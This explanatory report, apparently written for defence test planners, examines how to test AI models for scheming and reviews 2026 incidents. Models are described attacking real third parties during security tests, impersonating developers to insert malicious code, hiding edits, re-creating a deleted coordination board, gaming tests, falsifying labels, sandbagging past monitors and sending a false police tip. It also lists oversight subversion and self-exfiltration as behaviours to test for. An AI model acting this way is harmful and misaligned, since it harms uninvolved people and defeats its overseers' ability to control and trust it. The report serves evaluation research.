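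Astra also wrote about tests more often. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A model that leaves the planted server alone passes only if it does so because it thinks attacking the server would be wrong, since a model that holds back because it has spotted a trap has shown only that it can spot traps. OpenAI had another model read the chains of thought to distinguish these reasons, but the company accepts that this cannot establish what caused the behaviour. In the hacking test, most of Astra's metagaming concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible.

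Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days in six environments. In one, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt included an explanation that inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. When Apollo asked follow-up questions about earlier falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction.

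By the formula for clean trials, 20,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate under those prompts is below 0.015%. Few defence programmes could expect a better record. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. At the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo had little time to investigate.

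A favourable overall verdict can also miss behaviour that appears in a new scenario. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that, two months earlier, Apollo's evaluators had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This does not contradict the 36 falsified runs, since the verdict was relative and concerned catastrophic harm, but a buyer who read only the verdict would not have expected those runs.

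The most useful of OpenAI's own experiments may be one that reused 54,218 coding tasks its staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

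These replays looked fairly real. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the original from a pair of records, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). Astra still voiced suspicion in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol in the full set and about 57% fewer when the runs with voiced suspicion were left out, which suggests that voiced suspicion does not explain its advantage. Unspoken suspicion could still have played a part, and the monitor relied on chains of thought, which reveal less about misconduct in Astra than in earlier models.

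### Test awareness in the current Claude models

Anthropic's 2026 models have shown a similar trend. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. It found that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had a significant awareness of tests that was "not always verbalized". Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that when Mythos 5 did something reckless for a user, it represented the act as a transgression while carrying it out. More training on what the rules are would probably not help much in such cases.

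*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives results from automated audits of Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit record, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. By November, 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures do not measure how often a model says that it is in a test.

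The choice might have been harmless, and might have been better or worse than what the model would otherwise have done. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, a test team cannot adjust a measured failure rate. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same as it does elsewhere would be perfectly testable, and Anthropic asks its models for this consistency in its published principles.

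One small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes adding a line to a task on which the model tended to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice had not previously known of any model whose cheating depended on being told about a test.

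Fable 5.2 had seemed unusually honest on peralice's wider benchmark, where it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and in some runs it lied about the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice first suspected a fault in the grading program. The findings came from a couple of days' work, and peralice called them very tentative. But the experiment is easy to repeat, and it measures the effect that cheema found missing from the system card.

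Test awareness can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Testers who did not check how it got those answers would overestimate its research skill.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to low, and attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's approach to misalignment risk as "exploratory", in contrast to its established protocols for dangers such as cyberattacks.

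### Attacks on targets that models called simulated

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, casts doubt on the idea that models misbehave in tests only because they know that nothing in the test is real. AISI (2026) reports that its staff discovered in July 2026 that models had acted against real people during cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models.

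The institute then rebuilt the test as a simulation to study why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

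"This is only a simulation" may therefore be an excuse a model gives for an action it would take anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its targets are fake. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 mostly behaved well when it suspected a test, while Mythos 5 used the same suspicion to justify behaving badly, so testers cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look better than it is.

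OpenAI asked the institute to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in a similar simulation before release. Astra faced hard cybersecurity problems after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs it attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. It invented identities, made honest contributions to win the developers' trust, and then offered malicious code. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

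The drop is encouraging, but a rate of two in 500 still matters for an act of this kind, and a test of 299 runs would have about a 30% chance of recording no cases. In a sample of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the exercise every time, so it did not simply overlook them. It often requested permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised some of them as automated. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

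### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), an earlier paper by researchers at the same institute, warns against reading too much into such experiments. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a word, but she may just have been naming two things in front of her. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted much of his signing.

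Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming, where, they argue, researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. They also criticise studies that lack proper control conditions or use scenarios that lead a model towards the bad behaviour. A transcript of a model plotting blackmail does not show how often the model would do this, or whether it would act just as oddly in a scenario with nothing at stake. The model may also be continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training data includes many about rebellious machines.

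The criticism was fair for much of the early evidence, but later experiments have answered parts of it. The 17 falsified runs in 10,000 are a measured frequency rather than an anecdote. The blackmail study had controls from the beginning and described its own scenarios as contrived. The comparison of 60 attacks with two after the instructions were changed is the kind of controlled test the critics wanted, and both sides can use the result: Astra can carry out a deceptive attack unprompted, and how often it does so depends heavily on its instructions.

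Researchers have also defended leading scenarios as stress tests, as CNAS does. The Mythos 5 incident strengthens this defence, because a scenario about attacking strangers' software would have looked far-fetched before a model attacked real people's software.

The complaint about theory has held up better. Schoen and colleagues counted covert actions, which avoids guessing at motives but groups a model that hides a shortcut with one that has a long-term plan. Using another model to judge motives from a chain of thought reintroduces the guessing. The motive matters to a test team mainly when it has to predict whether the model will do the same thing elsewhere.

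### Rates that depend on the prompt

There is now strong evidence that models can scheme. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, can underperform on purpose without being detected by monitors built to catch this behaviour, known as sandbagging. The company admitted, in a statement quoted by the AI policy publication Transformer, that it would probably not catch the model if it did this covertly. Any test meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous depends on the model performing as well as it can.

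The scheming rates measured in experiments apply only to particular prompts. A sentence about scope in the prompt cut Astra's attacks thirtyfold, and a sentence about benchmarks cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths. A model therefore has no single scheming rate that a test master plan could use as a measure. The plan would have to specify the instructions, tools and permissions the model will have in service, and testers would also have to vary them, because three million users will not all write the same careful prompt.

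All the experiments above take place in companies, software projects and hacking exercises, and very little published work tests for scheming on military tasks. The military task most like these experiments is a cyber mission, where an operator who sends a model against one network needs it to stay off the others. Mythos 5 and Astra sometimes crossed that limit. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards, and a military customer that wants fewer restrictions on lawful use might ask for a similar configuration.

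Tests are also harder to distinguish from reality in the military than in an office, because armed forces rehearse constantly, often with the software and message formats they use in operations. A model that has seen many exercises might mistake a real operation for another exercise, and the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that it could then act against real people on the basis of a bad argument. Units commonly mark drill messages with the word "exercise" to prevent people from making this mistake. For a model like Fable 5.2, that label could have the same effect as the added line about a benchmark, and the unit would then learn only how the model behaves when told it is in a drill.

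## What has gone wrong in real use?

AI models have misled their users in ordinary conversations, broken into other organisations' computers and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Most of the break-ins happened during safety tests with a live internet connection, which let models working on artificial tasks harm real organisations. These situations, unlike the staged experiments, were not designed to find out whether a model would misbehave.

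A test team needs to know the cause of each failure, because the remedies differ. The model may lack the ability to do the job or to understand its situation. It may be reward hacking, or it may overstep a restriction to finish its assigned task. It may also be scheming, which requires hiding its goals or abilities from the people responsible for it. Making the model more capable should fix a lack of ability but could make the other problems worse.

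### GPT-5's false claims to users

The clearest figures from ordinary use concern small deceptions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. CNAS explains that the deception was "knowing" in the sense that GPT-5's claims to the user contradicted its own chain of thought. For example, it made up facts and citations, and said it had done things it had not.

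This definition excludes honest mistakes. Reward hacking is a more likely cause, since an answer with a citation looks better than one without, and training may have rewarded that appearance. CNAS argues that training by reward gives models an incentive to find and exploit loopholes without being detected. It also mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests to make it seem that it had completed a coding task, even when its instructions forbade this. Both models hid something from their users, which is one element of scheming, but neither case shows a goal beyond getting the work accepted.

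If the military's three million users each received one reasoning response a day, a rate of 2.1% would mean 63,000 deceptive responses daily. An intelligence analyst might rely on one that cites an invented source. The true rate could be higher, because a chain of thought does not always show a model's goals accurately, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes.

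OpenAI's later replays of coding tasks do not show whether such deception has become rarer, because the monitor checked only for serious misbehaviour, which might not include an invented citation.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's September pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they did so autonomously during safety testing. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents had found a way out of containment. If so, they overstepped a restriction, which a model connected to the internet by accident would not have to do.

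OpenAI's researchers gave more details at a security conference in August. For several weeks, the agents had used one of the company's internal software systems as a message board to share exploits, credentials and assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board. The agents then re-created it by another method and resumed working together.

This looks like the resistance to correction that CNAS describes as a danger of misalignment. But the agents may simply have replaced a tool that stopped working so that they could continue their shared task. To call it scheming, investigators would need to show that the agents understood the deletion as an attempt to stop them and hid the new board for that reason. The details Scientific American reports are consistent with either explanation.

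After the breach, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored access case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

About a month later, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Someone may have misconfigured the network, or the model may have got past a barrier, and only the second would be evidence about the model's tendencies. Without more detail, the incident fits none of the four labels. It does show that a developer could lose control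 of a model's access even after it had just spent weeks securing its research systems.

### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

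| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
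| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Decided at first that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept asserting that it was in a simulation |

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for simulated ones. On that account, the models' main fault was that they couldn't recognise whether they were in a real or simulated environment.

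By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Its researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did not do so while it was trying to finish the task. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it more often acknowledged possible harm but carried on attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

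Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, so it counts as overstepping. Opus 4.7's error looks more like poor judgement about the scope of the exercise, since it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model decided to stop, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so that decision is less reassuring than it seems.

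Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is evidence against scheming, but some doubt remains about Mythos 5 because an analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure of being in a simulation than it claimed. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

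Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A defence test master plan could easily have the same gap, because planners do not usually test how a system behaves when the test itself is broken.

### Fake identities in a British test

Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during the July test, where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

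The evidence of concealment is stronger here than in Anthropic's tests. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, but when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also considered coming back under a new identity.

But the agent was deceiving the project's maintainers, who had no part in the test, to finish the task AISI had set. The hoarding depot assistant, by contrast, lied to the army it worked for to serve a goal of its own. Mythos 5's behaviour is probably best described as overstepping through deception. A military cyber unit might want an agent that can deceive an enemy, but it could not use one that also decides for itself whom to deceive.

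The share of runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, which made similar bad behaviour easier.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempts from succeeding.

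Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 carried out the attack only because it did not realise that the maintainer was a real person. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, then simulated what happened next. Each piece suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16, so ignorance alone does not explain the attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 samples (12%).

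### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

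Most of these cases count as overstepping. Anthropic calls the pattern "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. In one case it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A person would probably know, even without training in computer security, that the fee applied to them too.

The best-known case fits less well. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned on 18 July to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

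Claude had no barrier to bypass in this case, and its instructions arguably invited it to fill in the form. It lacked the judgement to treat a murder investigation differently from a practice exercise, so the failure is best classed as a lack of ability. Claude did make a false statement to the police, but the published accounts contain no sign that it tried to hide this from Anthropic.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had submitted the tip. The police had not noticed the tip, and they objected to the delay in detecting and reporting it. Landymore (2026) also covered this in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts in July, but it looked first at hacking tests, where it expected the worst cases, and only later at other tests with internet access. Claude had sent the false information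 to a murder inquiry during an ordinary browsing task, which was a low priority for the review.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, nobody outside the company, including a defence buyer, can tell whether Claude oversteps once in a hundred web tasks or once in a million.

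### Did the agents just do what people asked?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the break-ins. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that led to the break-ins. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American in August 2026. In her view, machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but defeat its purpose. In these cases, she says, people had built agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments. She worries more about people giving capable agents the means to do harm.

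Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, draws a different lesson from the same incidents. The agents repeatedly took actions that their operators had not authorised when those actions looked useful. He finds it significant that this happened with several companies' models, because the companies have failed to prevent it despite having billions of dollars at stake. Meta has since disclosed a case of its own, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Hobbhahn does not think the science is mature enough to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

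There is good evidence for Mitchell's reading. Anthropic's models had false information about their internet access and no stated limits on their targets. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. Clearer instructions also made Astra's simulated attacks much rarer. But bad set-ups do not explain everything. A fee on a public database does not imply permission to take the data without paying, and AISI found that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

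In the most dramatic break-ins, the agent was told it was offline when it was online. That is hardly correct employment, so these cases are weaker evidence of unreliability than they first appear. Some of Anthropic's October cases are less serious but stronger evidence, because an ordinary user would expect a model to respect an access restriction without being told to.

Mitchell is right about who is responsible, but Hobbhahn's reading is more useful for predicting what will happen next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all employ specialists in testing AI, yet each had a test affect the real world within a few months. A military unit setting up an agent in a hurry is unlikely to make fewer mistakes, so it would need a model that stays within reasonable limits even when its instructions are incomplete.

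### The lack of a public military case

No comparable case from military use appears to be public. Even CNAS, writing about national security, takes its examples of misalignment from laboratories and commercial models.

This is only weak evidence that military systems have been free of such problems. Armed forces keep many accidents secret, and they may not notice all of them. Anthropic had full transcripts of its tests and still took about seven months to find one of its break-ins. CNAS suspects that misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, where situations are unfamiliar and an enemy is trying to disrupt the system.

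The civilian cases also undermine the assumption behind how armed forces stage their testing, that a system can do little damage before officials approve it for use. Hobbhahn wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted, that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". If a defence programme tests a capable agent on a network connected to operational systems, those systems are exposed from the first day of developmental testing.

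## Can testing under operational conditions close the gap?

Operational tests should be better than laboratory tests at exposing a scheming system, because they look more like real use and give the system more opportunity and reason to misbehave. The Department of Defense wrote its rules for these tests to find ordinary faults, but the realism they require also removes many of the signs a model could use to recognise a test.

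### What realism changes

In a laboratory, the hoarding depot assistant would manage invented stock for invented units, and would gain nothing by falsifying the ledger. In an operational test at the depot, real units would want the pumps it was hoarding. It would have permission to edit the working ledger, and its delivery notes would come from real companies. The assistant would therefore have less reason to suspect an audit and more to gain from a false report. Realism also helps with systems that cannot recognise a test, such as the agent that ran right instead of collecting the coin, because a working depot varies in ways planners may not think of.

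Realistic conditions can have a large effect on test results. The system in the earlier example acted badly in 5% of the cases it took for real use and recognised 98% of tests, so it had a 74% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If realistic conditions cut its recognition of tests to 50%, it would act badly in 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, of trials. Its chance of passing would then be 0.975^299, or about 1 in 2,000.

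| Share of tests the system recognises | Failure rate in trials | Chance of 299 clean trials |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Testers don't have to fool the system every time. A test that the system recognises four times out of five would still catch it 95% of the time.

The table assumes that the system misbehaves at a fixed rate. An assistant that adjusted its misbehaviour to the risk, as in the game-theory models of Kovařík and colleagues, would still pass about 37% of the time. But the rate of misbehaviour that served it best, in cases it believed were real, would fall from one in six to one in 150. With such a system, making tests more realistic improves behaviour in service more than it improves the chance of catching the system in the test.

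### Eight behaviours to test for

Pistillo and Stix propose a way to build this kind of testing into the defence process. They want agencies to test a model for at least eight behaviours, which the table illustrates with invented examples from the depot.

| Behaviour | What the model tries to do | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Disable the mechanism that oversees it | Switches off the log that auditors read |
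| Self-exfiltration | Copy out what it believes are its own weights, the numbers that make up the model | Sends the files to an outside server before an upgrade |
| Sandbagging | Underperform on purpose | Miscounts stock in a trial to avoid a transfer to other work |
| Sabotage | Undermine a task or system | Corrupts the data that its replacement needs |
| Covert whistleblowing | Report information without telling the user | Emails the developer about a secret reserve |
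| Reward hacking | Game a reward or measure | Marks half-filled orders as complete |
| Covert privilege escalation | Secretly gain access to a restricted tool | Uses an officer's password to approve its own orders |
| Intentional lying | Misstate facts, including facts about its own actions and abilities | Reports 40 pumps when it knows there are 60 |

Testers can identify some of these, such as a disabled log or a secret email, from behaviour alone. Sandbagging and lying are harder to identify because testers have to show that the poor result or false answer was deliberate. For example, the assistant that misread a label also reported 40 pumps, but by mistake. Not everything on the list requires scheming, since a model may game a measure just to get a good score.

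Pistillo and Stix drew up the list in October 2025 and called it a minimum. The list only loosely fits the worst incidents of 2026. Claude Mythos 5's main misbehaviour, for instance, was attacking people outside the exercise to finish its task. A test plan written now should probably include that as a ninth behaviour.

### From the laboratory to the depot and back

Under the proposal, developmental testers first look for the eight behaviours in a controlled environment, where a misbehaving model can do little harm. Only models that seem reliable enough go on to operational testing, where testers repeat the evaluations in realistic conditions. They begin with jobs such as automating documents, in which the model has few permissions and mistakes have little effect. They also start with unclassified information, because a misaligned model might leak whatever it sees during the test. They then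 gradually raise the stakes and give the model more access.

If something suspicious happens, the model goes back to developmental testing. Pistillo and Stix suggest having a weaker but more trusted model watch for suspicious outputs. When it flags one, testers save everything the tested model had seen up to that point, stop the live work, and run thousands of simulations of what the tested model might have done next. Suppose the depot assistant writes, "Hold 20 pumps back until after the inspection." That could be innocent. If testers rerun the episode 3,000 times and the assistant alters the ledger in 300 of them, they learn much more than they could by waiting for it to happen again at the depot. Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method to study Mythos 5's attack, so it is practical for at least some incidents.

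The gradual start may not reveal a scheming model. A low-stakes job is safe partly because it offers such a model little to gain, so the model may do the job well despite its hidden goal. Good behaviour at one stage is a reason to try the next, but it is weak evidence of how the model will behave once it has far more power. Pistillo and Stix also want red teams to attack the safeguards around the model, in case it passes all the tests.

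### Limits that depend on the provocation

Before testing starts, agencies would write an acceptable failure rate for each evaluation into the test master plan. They would also set a minimum procedure, covering which evaluations to run at each stage, how many times, with what resources and with how much access to the model. If the model exceeds an acceptable failure rate in developmental testing, the agency should reconsider whether to begin operational testing.

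Because nobody can yet set an exact threshold for scheming, Pistillo and Stix treat the acceptable rates as a range. For now, they would set cautious limits to exclude models that are clearly unacceptable. The limit could be 0% for something like warfighting. No test can show that the rate is zero, so a 0% limit can only mean no failures in a stated number of trials, and that number determines how strict the limit is.

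The way testers provoked the behaviour also affects what the failure rates imply about service. If an officer orders the assistant to keep the shelves full at any cost and it then hides pumps, the order explains part of the behaviour, and the army can avoid giving such orders. If the assistant hides pumps without such an order, it probably acquired the goal in training and may pursue it at every depot that uses the assistant. Ten failures of the first kind could be less worrying than one of the second.

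A range weakens the master plan, because a programme manager whose model falls within it could argue that the model passed. The plan could prevent this by also specifying what happens after each result. For example, the assistant might move to the next stage if it hid stock at most once in 3,000 unprovoked trials, and be eliminated if it did so more than ten times. Any result in between would send it back to developmental testing.

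Pistillo and Stix's sample clause for a master plan has blanks for the hours of red-teaming, the red team's experience and access, the number of tests, and the maximum number of instances of a behaviour that the team may find. This is a sensible limit on what a determined search finds, but, as with any red-teaming, it does not limit the failure rate in ordinary use. A master plan would also need a limit on the failure rate for tasks that testers draw at random from real work.

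### Thirty thousand clean trials

At the US military's planned scale, one scheming request in 10,000 would mean about 300 a day, so a programme might want to show that the true rate is lower. With 95% confidence, this takes

ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) = 29,956

clean trials, or about 30,000. If each trial took a crew ten minutes, the test would take 5,000 hours. Seven crews working around the clock would need almost all of the 30 days that the January strategy allows for fielding a new model.

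The calculation holds only if the model cannot tell that it is in a test. If it recognises half of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, testers need about 60,000 trials. If it recognises 98%, they need about 1.5 million. Since testers don't know how often the model recognises a trial, they can't be sure how many trials they need.

Even if a model could not tell that it was being tested, operational trials would usually miss rare triggers. If a trigger comes up once in a million uses, 30,000 random trials have only about a 3% chance of including it. Laboratory tests may be better at finding triggers, because testers can set the clock to next year or change a road trip into a fishing trip. On a working supply network, changing the date would disrupt real orders.

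### Traps that models recognise

Operational testers could also set up a honeypot, a tempting chance for the model to misbehave that looks real but that testers are watching, such as an unlocked ledger on a day when the auditors seem to be away. Pistillo and Stix concede that realistic honeypots are hard to build and that testers would have to keep updating them as models get better at recognising tests.

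Laboratory evaluators have already run into this problem. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misalignment, according to its statement quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the same model. According to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", and noted that artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them.

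A military test has its own clues that it is a test, such as extra observers, newly installed recording equipment and staff emails about the schedule. Testers can hide much of this from the model, but a convincing test must also include the things a model would check, and some of these, such as an outside supplier's confirmation of a delivery, are hard to fake.

### Real access and real damage

The more realistic the test, the more harm a failure can do. A system that recognises half of its tests and acts badly in 5% of the rest will first fail after about 40 trials on average. Testers can delete a false entry in a copy of a ledger, but if the assistant emails a classified inventory to a journalist, they will have found the failure without being able to undo the leak.

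People outside a test may have to deal with the damage it causes. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with a commercial AI model, but the model's safeguards got in the way. It then used an open Chinese model, according to *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. The article argues that safeguards can hamper defenders, but for a test team it matters more that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

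Risk limits how realistic a test can be. Testers can give a model real documents and real users at fairly low risk, but they most want to know what it would do with real power, and they can only observe that directly by giving it some. The alternative is a simulation good enough that the model treats it as real.

### Replaying real conversations

The best-developed attempt at such a simulation is the replay method that OpenAI published in June 2026 and later used on GPT-6 Astra. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model reply instead. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it finds are used to predict how often each kind will occur after release.

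The replays were hard to distinguish from real use. When asked to classify records, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This is a problem for proposals such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, which would make standard benchmarks a continuous part of defence testing. Benchmarks are useful for comparing how well models do a job, but they are very easy to recognise as tests.

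According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The replays predicted large changes between models well, but across all 20 behaviours they forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. A defence programme with a limit of one in 10,000 would have approved the model by a wide margin, then found that the real rate was three and a half times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix.

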